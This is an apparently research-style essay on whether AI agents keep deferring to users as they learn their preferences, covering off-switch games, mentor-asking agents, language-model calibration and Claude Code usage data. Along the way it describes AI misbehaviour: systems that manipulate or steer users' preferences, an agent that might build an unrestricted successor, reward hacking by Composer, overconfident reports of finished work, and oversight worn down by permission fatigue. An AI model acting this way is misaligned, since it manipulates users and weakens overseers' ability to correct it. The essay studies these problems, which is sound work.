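| 1/300 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.00015 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.00096 |

In the last row, Robbie gets 16 observations in the time he used to get one, and averaging them cuts the noise variance to a sixteenth. If answering a question reduces Harriet's payoff by 0.01, he keeps asking forever in the first case but eventually stops in the other two. Drift therefore preserves deference least when the agent watches its user closely.

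Robbie also has to know that her preferences drift. If he assumes they are fixed, he calculates a standard deviation of 0.25 after 63 observations. But with q at 1/3, his typical error is about 2.6, larger than the 2 he started with.

Some preferences drift much faster than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics and sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Hunger can change what someone wants within hours, while values are relatively persistent. Drift would therefore probably give Robbie reason to keep asking what Harriet wants for dinner long after he had stopped asking about the things she cares most deeply about, including her wish to stay in charge of him.

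Asking can also change the answer. People rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or price them, and choosing an option often makes them like it more. Kanwal and Tran report that this last effect is strongest when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Many of the cases in which Robbie is unsure enough to ask may well involve such preferences.

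### Agents that influence the preferences they track

An assistant that follows someone's changing preferences may be able to steer them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person whose reward function changes over time, partly in response to what an AI system does. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will expose him to the theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

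Designers might instead hold the system to the preferences Bob had at the start. But if he already believed the theories then, the system will keep showing them to him and will revive his interest if he loses it. Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The system would push him into that life and keep him there.

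Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system and find that each one either risks rewarding influence people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective requires the system to do at least as well as inaction, as judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either, since the reward for clickbait comes immediately and the harm comes later.

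Their analysis doesn't include an off switch, but influence can weaken the incentive to defer without the agent learning anything. Suppose Robbie gets Harriet so used to his standard grocery order that its average value to her rises from 1 to 2. Her preferences still drift, and his uncertainty about the order's value still has a standard deviation of 1, but his incentive to defer, Δ, drops from 0.083 to 0.0085, so he asks less often, and she seldom objects.

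People may not notice when this happens to them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated the options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI agent. Those who talked to manipulative agents afterward rated the best options lower and the harmful ones higher, yet they rated the agents themselves much as the other participants did. The experimenters had built those agents to manipulate, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary assistant would do. But a preference learner that took the later ratings at face value would conclude that it had been giving good advice.

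Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should regulate how AI systems change people's preferences, for example by limiting manipulation and favouring changes that people endorse on reflection. That seems a better aim than satisfying whatever preferences result. But the agent would also have to learn which changes Harriet would endorse, and it could be confidently wrong about that too.

### Choices of a new kind

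Robbie can be sure about everything Harriet has bought so far and still know nothing about a new kind of purchase. Suppose an order's value to her is

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is the amount of fresh food in the order, x₂ is the amount of ready-made food, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are what each is worth to her. Robbie's beliefs about the two weights start out independent, with means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 2 each. Every order so far has had x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so 63 observations have told him about w₁ and nothing about w₂. He now considers two orders:

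| Order | Variance of U | Standard deviation | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh food only (1, 0) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0000018 |
| Fresh and ready-made food (1, 1) | 0.0625 + 4 | 2.02 | 0.40 |

For the second order, his incentive to ask is about as strong as it was for ordinary orders before he had seen anything.

This is the most attractive way to keep an agent unsure, because the agent asks the human only about what it doesn't know. But it works only if Robbie's model can represent the new feature, and his model of hotels left out the garden.

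His prior also has to avoid correlating the two weights too strongly. If he assumed a correlation of 0.9 between them at the start, his observations of fresh food would cut his standard deviation for ready-made food from 2 to 0.9, even though Harriet had never bought any ready-made food. Some of this is unavoidable because every useful agent generalises from old cases to new ones, but the generalisation is only as reliable as the assumed correlation.

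Robbie's doubt about ready-made food also runs out once Harriet starts buying it and he can learn from her choices. An agent in a varied job will keep meeting new features, whereas one that reorders groceries may meet very few. When something is new to Robbie, it may also be new to Harriet, so her answers may be least reliable when he has most reason to ask.

### Overstated uncertainty

Designers could also make Robbie more uncertain than his evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this for a robot that serves customers with different preferences and gets a noisy signal of what each one wants. Making the robot treat the signal as noisier than it is strengthened its incentive to defer. But the robot produced the most value for customers when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and that value fell as the designer added more uncertainty.

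The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. For example, suppose Robbie can propose one of k orders, and Harriet wants only one of them, worth 10 to her, and refuses all the others. If he uses what he knows, he proposes the right one and she gets 10. If he is so unsure that he picks at random, she gets 10/k on average, so she loses nothing when there is only one possible order, 5 when there are two, and 9 when there are ten. She can veto a bad order, but that doesn't get her the one she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that oversight will probably be harder to encourage in this way as AI systems make more complex decisions.

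Even with a single option, the losses from unnecessary questions add up. Suppose Robbie's evidence justifies a standard deviation of 0.25, but his designers fix it at 1. He believes that asking is worth 0.083, so he asks every time, and Harriet loses 0.01 per question. Over 1,000 such decisions she loses 10, the value of ten average orders, while the expected harm her answers prevent is only 0.0018 in total.

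Robbie might also discover that his uncertainty was exaggerated. With a standard deviation of 1, he expects Harriet to refuse about one order in six, so the chance of her accepting 100 different orders in a row should be about one in 30 million. If she does accept them all, he has good reason to think he knows her better than he was built to believe. To preserve the false doubt, his designers would have to stop him from learning how accurate he is, which would also stop him from finding out if he was less accurate than he thought.

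### Agents that ask a mentor for help

Other researchers let the agent become confident about familiar situations and try to make it ask for help before it does anything unprecedented. Most of these agents maximise a reward signal, and none of them infer preferences from behaviour. The human is a "mentor" who can choose actions for the agent.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many models of how its actions lead to rewards. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, then picks the plan with the best worst case among them. It hands control to a mentor with some probability when the mentor might do much better, and always does so when even its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

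The agent is cautious because of a doubt that ordinary experience cannot remove. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling its off switch, one of its models matches the true model up to that event and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the zero-reward model and expects to gain nothing by causing the event, so it either does something else or calls the mentor.

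Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never causes the event before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the prior probability of the disaster model. If w is one in a thousand and the designers want 99 per cent assurance, they need β to be 0.99999. They don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The mentor doesn't have to recognise a disaster either, only to avoid causing one.

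The agent also eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. The proofs don't establish how fast this happens. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design and a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After receiving good rewards for a while, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and a large possible loss. It defers to a mentor whenever the predicted value of its best plan drops to −1 or below.

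The expected number of steps on which this happens, over the agent's whole existence, is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1 / w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. If L is 1,000, γ is 0.9 and w is 0.001, the limit is about 69,000 steps, however long the agent runs.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, so that it can learn from its mentors. The probability of starting a random handover at step t is 1/∛t, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step one million. These handovers get longer over time, so with the same γ a mentor would still be acting just under a fifth of the time around step one million.

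For a large enough L, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor has. The L required depends on the length of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and doubles with each extra bit. Doubling L also doubles the limit on safety handovers, so protection against subtler disasters may require much more of the mentors' time. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may also be unable to achieve anything its mentors couldn't.

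This agent has only part of the uncertainty that matters for an assistance game. It really does not know what follows a new event, but its designers decide how bad an outcome it should fear, and a fixed rule makes it yield. Between handovers, it plans as if it would never have to yield. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restriction, which a mentor could be powerless to stop.

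### How much asking is enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and has to get through T rounds without an irreparable mistake. They prove that if the agent's rate of asking falls to zero as T grows, then in the worst case its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches one, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, situations fall into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent in the others. An agent that hasn't asked about most regions has to guess in them, and the small risks from guessing add up.

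The result is much better if an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the mentor's behaviour, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then follows its best guess about what the mentor would do, but asks when it hasn't seen the mentor take that action in a similar enough situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that as T grows, both the agent's rate of asking and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approach zero.

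Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Apart from constant factors, their limit on the rate of asking falls as

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If one number is enough, the agent has to run 10,000 times as long for the limit to fall tenfold. With ten numbers, it has to run 10²² times as long. The guarantee therefore allows an agent in a complicated world to go on asking at almost the same rate for as long as anyone would use it. An initial set of examples could reduce this considerably.

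The mentor has to be available whenever the agent asks, and to show it what to do before it acts. That is harder than approving or refusing a proposal, as Harriet does. The mentor needn't be the best possible guide, but the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for some use of AI is almost always safe, it may be better not to attempt that use. The agent must also be able to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do.

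These agents ask because a rule requires it, not because they are uncertain about anyone's preferences. The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed. If Harriet's tastes change, the agent can keep doing what she showed it last year without asking, because the situation still looks familiar. To avoid this, it would also need a model of how her tastes change.

The guarantees also don't cover a person who wants to interrupt the agent while it is doing something familiar. The pessimistic agents come closest to covering this case, because they avoid unprecedented events and disabling the off switch can be one. But if a mentor ever disables the switch for maintenance, the event has a precedent and Cohen and Hutter's guarantee no longer covers it. With Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, a larger L extends the protection to later occurrences. Otherwise the designers have to rely on a narrower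 event that still has no precedent, such as disabling the switch without an engineer's order.

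## Whether current AI systems grow surer of what users want as they see more of them

Robbie's uncertainty has so far been a number in a formula, but in a real system someone has to measure it. This is easiest if the system stores its beliefs in a form that people can read, as at least one assistant for a large assistance game does. Language models store no explicit beliefs about θ, so experimenters have to infer a model's beliefs from its recommendations and stated confidence.

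### An assistant with explicit beliefs

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for an assistance game set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human has a house plan that the assistant can't see. Both can place or break blocks in a grid of 1,100 positions, and together they gain a point for each correct move and lose one for each incorrect move. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

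No computer could apply Bayes's rule to each of those houses. The assistant instead uses a neural network that takes the history of both players' moves as input. For every position in the grid, the network gives a probability for each of ten types of block, including air. During training the designers know the right house, and they adjust the network to give it a higher probability. Their scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, so training pushes the network towards the posterior that Bayes's rule would give. A second output predicts the human's next move. The assistant uses both outputs to compare possible sequences of moves before it chooses one.

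In the tests, the assistant learned from context, and its only information about each new house was the moves it had seen. During training, the network tended to overfit to the most recent houses as its weights were updated, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for straying from its earlier predictions. An assistant that kept updating its weights after release might similarly overfit to its most recent users.

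They compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation, as language models mostly do. One imitated a simulated human builder, and the other then trained further on the moves of an expert human assistant. Each worked with the same simulated human:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human's block moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Imitates human builders | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
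| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

A standard reinforcement-learning method did little better than imitation. In a separate test it built at most 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero. To reach even that figure, the designers had to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might keep the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

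In the user study, participants built the same house alone, with the better of the two imitators, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to correction. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it broke the rest of the extra blocks. So a small human action could still change what the assistant did after it had acted on a wrong guess.

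The assistant seems to have grown surer of what the human wanted as it watched, since it could hardly have finished a roof it had never seen without inferring the shape from the human's moves. But the results measure how much the assistant helped, and an assistant can help a great deal while being overconfident. The game also has no off switch, so it doesn't test whether the assistant would let itself be shut down.

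Much of the theory assumes that people are noisily rational, but a model close to that assumption predicted real people's moves less accurately than one that simply imitated them. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the prediction error of eight models of a human builder, and the model close to noisy rationality scored 12.2, compared with 1.9 for the imitation model. They trained the final assistant with a model that combined imitation with planning.

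### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

An experimenter can check a language model's recommendations to measure its accuracy, which is how often it is right about the user. The experimenter can also ask the model how sure it is, which gives its stated confidence, or read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches accuracy.

More evidence can make a system more accurate but worse calibrated. Suppose Robbie picks the right hotel 60 per cent of the time and is 60 per cent sure of his choices. A month later he is right 80 per cent of the time but 95 per cent sure, so his calibration error has risen from zero to 15 points. Suppose again that a right booking is worth 1 to Harriet and a wrong one −1, and that she refuses every wrong one if asked. Asking her before booking now gains 0.2 on average, but Robbie estimates the gain at 0.05 and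 may stop asking too soon.

The confidence a model states also depends on how the experimenter asks for it, so a single figure means little without the method used to obtain it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model, given questions on which it should have been uncertain, wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of cases when it answered in words, 27 per cent when it could abstain, and 80 per cent when it had to give a number.

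### Learning from a user's choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared language models with an ideal learner that started with every set of user preferences equally likely and updated by Bayes's rule. They simulated 624 users, each with fixed preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user had chosen. After each round, it also recommended a flight from each of 100 new sets, without feedback.

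The last two columns below add what asking the user would be worth, with the same values for right and wrong bookings as in Robbie's example. They assume that the assistant knows its average accuracy but can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong:

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five | Value of asking after one round | Value of asking after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
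| Gemma 2 9B, as released | 37% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 70B, as released | 45% | 58% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Gemma trained on the ideal learner's guesses | 57% | 76% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Ideal learner | 58% | 81% | 0.42 | 0.19 |

In the eight models tested, uncertainty about the user failed to shrink when it should have. The ideal learner's reason to ask falls by more than half in four rounds because it needs less help. Gemma as released learned almost nothing from the user, so its reason to ask did not fall. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy rose only from 40 to 42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45 to 51, while picking at random would be right a third of the time. Only Llama 3 70B improved by more than ten points. Giving the models 30 rounds instead of five made no meaningful difference, nor did telling them to reason step by step.

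Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, but the training results will probably hold for longer. Qiu and colleagues trained some copies of each smaller model on the correct answers, meaning the flights users chose, and others on the ideal learner's guesses, many of which were wrong. Training on the guesses worked better, including on a hotel task that neither set of copies had trained on. On that task, Gemma's final accuracy was 66 per cent after training on guesses and 53 per cent after training on correct answers.

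Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, measured how evenly each of the two trained copies of Gemma spread its probability over the three flights. The correlation between the copy's uncertainty and the ideal learner's was 0.61 for the copy trained on guesses and 0.30 for the one trained on correct answers. Both copies were more certain than the ideal learner, and so more certain than the evidence justified.

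The researchers could also partly decode each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The copy trained on correct answers had worse beliefs, and its recommendations didn't use all the information in them. This matters for weight updates after release because records of use contain what people chose, not what an ideal learner would have guessed. A developer who simply trains on those records is therefore giving the model correct answers. The model will probably get better at predicting users, but it may learn less about when to be unsure.

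Qiu and colleagues also tested the assistants on the choices of 500 real people. The released models did well after one round but didn't improve after that. Most people's tastes in flights are predictable, so the models could do well with rules of thumb. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Such a model can be accurate on average without learning anything about the particular person it serves. If Harriet would pay extra for a later departure, the model won't learn this from five rounds of her choices.

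The ideal learner also had trouble with the real users, because it was ideal only for people who always choose in line with their preferences, and the real users didn't always do so. The language models trained on its guesses predicted these users' choices better than it did.

Other tests of preference learning have given mixed results. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) compares a language model that reads a person's past choices in its prompt with a Bayesian learner that updates on them. On four datasets, the language model fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. On the rest, it improved about as fast but started lower. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports that models can generally uncover a user's unstated preferences through conversation, though their success varies widely between tasks. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026),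 agents had to pick the right tool for each user with a summary of that user's history in the prompt. Their total shortfall from the best choices grew at a nearly constant rate, so they kept making mistakes about as often as before.

None of those three comparisons shows whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) measures accuracy, confidence and calibration. Two language models predicted whether a user would like or dislike the next comment on a Luxembourgish site, given what the user had liked before. Both were overconfident, and a simple statistical method was more accurate and better calibrated than either. With a longer history of the user, the language models became more accurate but less confident.

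The models became less confident as they learned more about a user, which is the opposite of what critics of preference uncertainty fear. Because they had started out overconfident, this brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. An assistant that used this confidence to decide when to ask would ask more often as it got to know someone. The effect of model size was less reassuring, since the model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 3 billion but had a greater calibration error. Training on the task substantially reduced the error.

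### How far learning from context follows Bayes's rule

Language models can come close to Bayesian updating when the evidence is simple. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models often started with poor priors, but with enough flips they updated roughly as Bayes's rule requires. The flips outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. An assistant might likewise give more weight to a user's past behavior than to what she tells it, although results about coins may not carry over to people. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes similar success with small models trained on tasks whose exact posterior is known.

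The match is weaker in less tidy tasks. An exact Bayesian learner with independent observations ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the observations come in, but language models don't, as *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, points out. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gives models a growing set of measurements of an unknown function and compares their confidence with that of a standard statistical method. The statistical method's uncertainty shrank fairly steadily and ended at the same point whatever order the measurements came in. The models' confidence dipped and recovered, and different orders could lead to different final answers.

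Long interactions seem to make this worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) follows models through games in which they have to infer hidden facts, and measures how closely each change in belief matches what Bayes's rule requires. The match was reasonable early on but decayed as the games continued, both in the beliefs the models stated and in those experimenters read from their internal activity. A theory of what happens to a Bayesian agent in the long run may therefore describe these models best at the start of a task.

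Beliefs can also drift while a model is only thinking. A Bayesian agent can't predict the direction in which its beliefs will change, a fact that Arbital uses in its argument about early resistance. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They had a second model read how strongly the first model believed something, on a scale from 0 to 1, as its reasoning went on. They then fitted a line to the changes:

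change in belief = M × (belief beforehand) + constant

For a Bayesian agent, M should be zero. A positive M means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. The study by He and colleagues covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with several prompts and three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of real events and 0.103 for disputed questions of value.

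If M is 0.1 and a model gives one claim a probability of 0.9 and another 0.4, each step of reasoning widens the gap between them by 0.05 on average. Random errors in the second model's first reading would tend to make M look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the result. In forecasting, larger values of M went with less accurate predictions. The models mostly had only their own reasoning to work from, so their uncertainty shrank without evidence. The effect was strongest on questions of value, which are probably closer than forecasts to the question of what a person wants.

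### Confidence that rises with the length of a conversation

A longer conversation usually contains more evidence, so rising confidence may be justified. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, separated the two. Models had to name a city from clues that arrived one at a time, for example that it was in Asia, then that it was inland, then that it had a tropical climate. At some point the experimenters replaced a clue with an exchange that contained no information, such as confirming that a hint was valid. They measured confidence by the probability that the model gave to its answer being true, or to the clues being sufficient to rule out every other answer:

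| Model and question | Confidence before | After an empty exchange | After a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: is the answer true? | 74% | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B: is the answer true? | 52% | 67% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: is the answer true? | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: are the clues sufficient? | 14% | 3% | 28% |

In the smallest of these models, confidence rose slightly more after an empty exchange than after a real clue. Llama 3.1 70B was right on only 19 per cent of turns, yet its calibration error averaged 66 points when it stated its confidence directly. The error was 5 points when the experimenters instead asked whether the information it had was sufficient.

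That second question is closer to what a preference learner needs to answer before it stops asking, because an agent can guess correctly that Harriet wants the cheap room while other explanations of her choices remain open. But the question worked better for some models than for others. Qwen 2.5 72B became less sure that the clues were sufficient after a real clue, as well as after an empty exchange. The effect of empty exchanges varied with the task, and in a game of twenty questions they lowered confidence on average.

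Debates provide an even clearer test. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue set topics over three rounds and privately rate their own chances of winning. When different models debated each other, average confidence rose from 73 to 83 per cent. When each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance was exactly 50 per cent, average confidence still rose, from 50 to 57 per cent. Only one side can win, so an argument that justified more confidence on one side would have to lower it on the other, which means the rise in the average can't have come from evidence.

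One possible cause is that a long conversation contains more of the model's own words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares how confident models are in the same answer when it appears as their own and when it appears as the user's. A model's confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question should add up to 100 per cent. It added up to 135 to 243 per cent when the user supplied the answer, and 198 to 315 per cent when the model did. If this carries over to preferences, an assistant that rereads its own recommendations may count them as evidence that it was right, much as Robbie counted his copied notes.

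Pushback from a user doesn't reliably restore doubt. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error rose from 6 to 26 points after a single persuasive message. The model gave up right answers for wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In 24 per cent of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The person could easily change the model's answer, but the model was then too confident in the new answer, whether or not the person was right.

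The same experiment suggests a partial remedy. The experimenters trained a small separate network on multi-turn conversations to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. On the same questions, this cut the calibration error after the persuasive message to about 2 points. The language model didn't change, so its internal activity must have contained better information about its reliability than its ordinary confidence did.

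More recent models are also overconfident, at least about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the chance that an agent had completed each of 100 difficult programming tasks. When the agent had failed, 62 per cent of the estimates put the chance of success at 70 per cent or more. Asking the models to look for faults lowered that share to 45 per cent, from 72 per cent under an ordinary review. These errors concern whether code works, not what a user wants, but an agent that wrongly thinks it has finished will see little reason to check with anyone.

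Confidence can also stay nearly the same when it should change. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), language models recommended products and places, some of which didn't exist in the catalogue they were meant to use. Their accuracy in recommending items that existed varied by 60 percentage points between catalogues, but their average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 per cent and depended mostly on the model. An assistant like this might seem suitably modest with one catalogue but be badly overconfident with another.

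### Context that changes a model's own views

Most of these experiments concern what a model believes about a user or a fact, but accumulated context can also change the views it expresses on moral and political questions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position, gave them a task, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 55 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 25 per cent. Positions also changed without any argument. Grok 4 changed its position on 27 per cent of political questions after reading long texts on related subjects. Models that did their own research changed less, by between 2 and 11 per cent.

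The experiment records only which side a model takes, so it can't show whether the model became surer or whether a change of side was justified. A model that never responded to a good argument would be worse than one that sometimes changed sides. But some of the questions were about whether to help with a potentially harmful request, and designers presumably don't want ten rounds of conversation to determine the model's answer to those.

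Geng and colleagues also gave the models tools and recorded which ones they used, since a choice of tool can imply a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 41 per cent of cases after the debates. When one model tried to persuade another, the stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while the choices of tool kept changing in later ones. A developer who checks a long-running agent only by asking for its views could therefore miss later changes in what it does.

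## Whether deployed agents ask and yield less as they learn

Records of ordinary use show what agents do, whatever views they state. The most detailed ones come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands for minutes or hours and can stop to ask at any point. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's researchers studied Claude Code, its own coding agent, and agents that customers had built on its models. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops:

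| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action go ahead automatically | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Claude's requests for clarification | On the simplest tasks | More than twice as frequent, on the most complex tasks |
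| Customers' agents: actions with some human involvement | 67%, on complex tasks | 87%, on the simplest tasks |

New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users hand over more decisions but still correct Claude, letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate doesn't measure how willingly Claude yields, because an interruption halts the work regardless of what the model would have done.

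Claude's questions are better evidence about the agent itself. Claude asks more often as tasks get harder, and its questions increase faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that the product's planning feature may affect the figures.

Anthropic compared interruptions by user experience but compared Claude's questions only by task complexity. An agent with an incentive to defer should show the pattern Anthropic found across tasks, but we can't infer from it whether an agent asks less as it gets to know a user. An agent that asked its regular users slightly less each month could have produced the same results.

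Claude's reasons for stopping also suggest how much learning about preferences could reduce its stops. In a sample of 500,000 turns, 35 per cent of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An agent that knew its user's preferences might skip many of these. Another 21 per cent were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12 per cent were to request missing credentials or access, which an agent could still need even if it knew all of its user's preferences.

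### Other reasons for asking to fall

Even if someone found that a coding agent asked its regular users less often over time, lower uncertainty about their preferences would be only one of several possible causes.

Product settings can suddenly change how often an agent asks for approval. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action, and Claude goes ahead unless the classifier blocks it. Approval requests would have fallen steeply that month, although no agent had learned anything about its user. Many people had already switched the requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

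Users' answers may also become less useful. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. In the off-switch game, asking helps only when the human correctly says no, so asking about a plan is probably far more useful than asking about a single command. An agent that asked about fewer commands might therefore lose little of the benefit of asking.

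When an agent asks for permission often, people can get worse at spotting dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Other things being equal, each request then prevents about 70 per cent less harm. The agent's incentive to defer can therefore shrink because the human has become less reliable, even if the agent is still just as uncertain about what the human wants. Anthropic published these figures in support of its new default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people with more to lose may be more careful.

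Growing trust is another explanation. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That fits the view that people correct an agent less when it needs less correction, but the models were improving too. Across all users, the longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes all contributed. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled, so the effects of a changing user base can be mistaken for changes in the agent.

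Easier tasks would also reduce questions. Suppose an agent asks in 5 per cent of turns on simple tasks and 12 per cent on hard ones. If simple tasks grow from half of its work to four fifths, its overall rate falls from 8.5 to 6.4 per cent, even though it asks as often as before on each kind of task. Claude Code's work has moved in the other direction. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, the estimated value of the average task rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. If the newer work leads the agent to ask more questions, it could hide a real fall in how often the agent asks on comparable tasks.

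The user's expertise also matters. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per message from an expert and five per message from a novice. Claude rated people as experts partly because they gave precise directions, which leave less to ask about. An agent might therefore ask someone fewer questions after a year because the person has learned how to instruct it.

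Training can make a model ask more often or less often. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so its questions partly reflect that training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Composer, a coding model that learns from its users after release. Cursor, the company that makes it, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its editing rate fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

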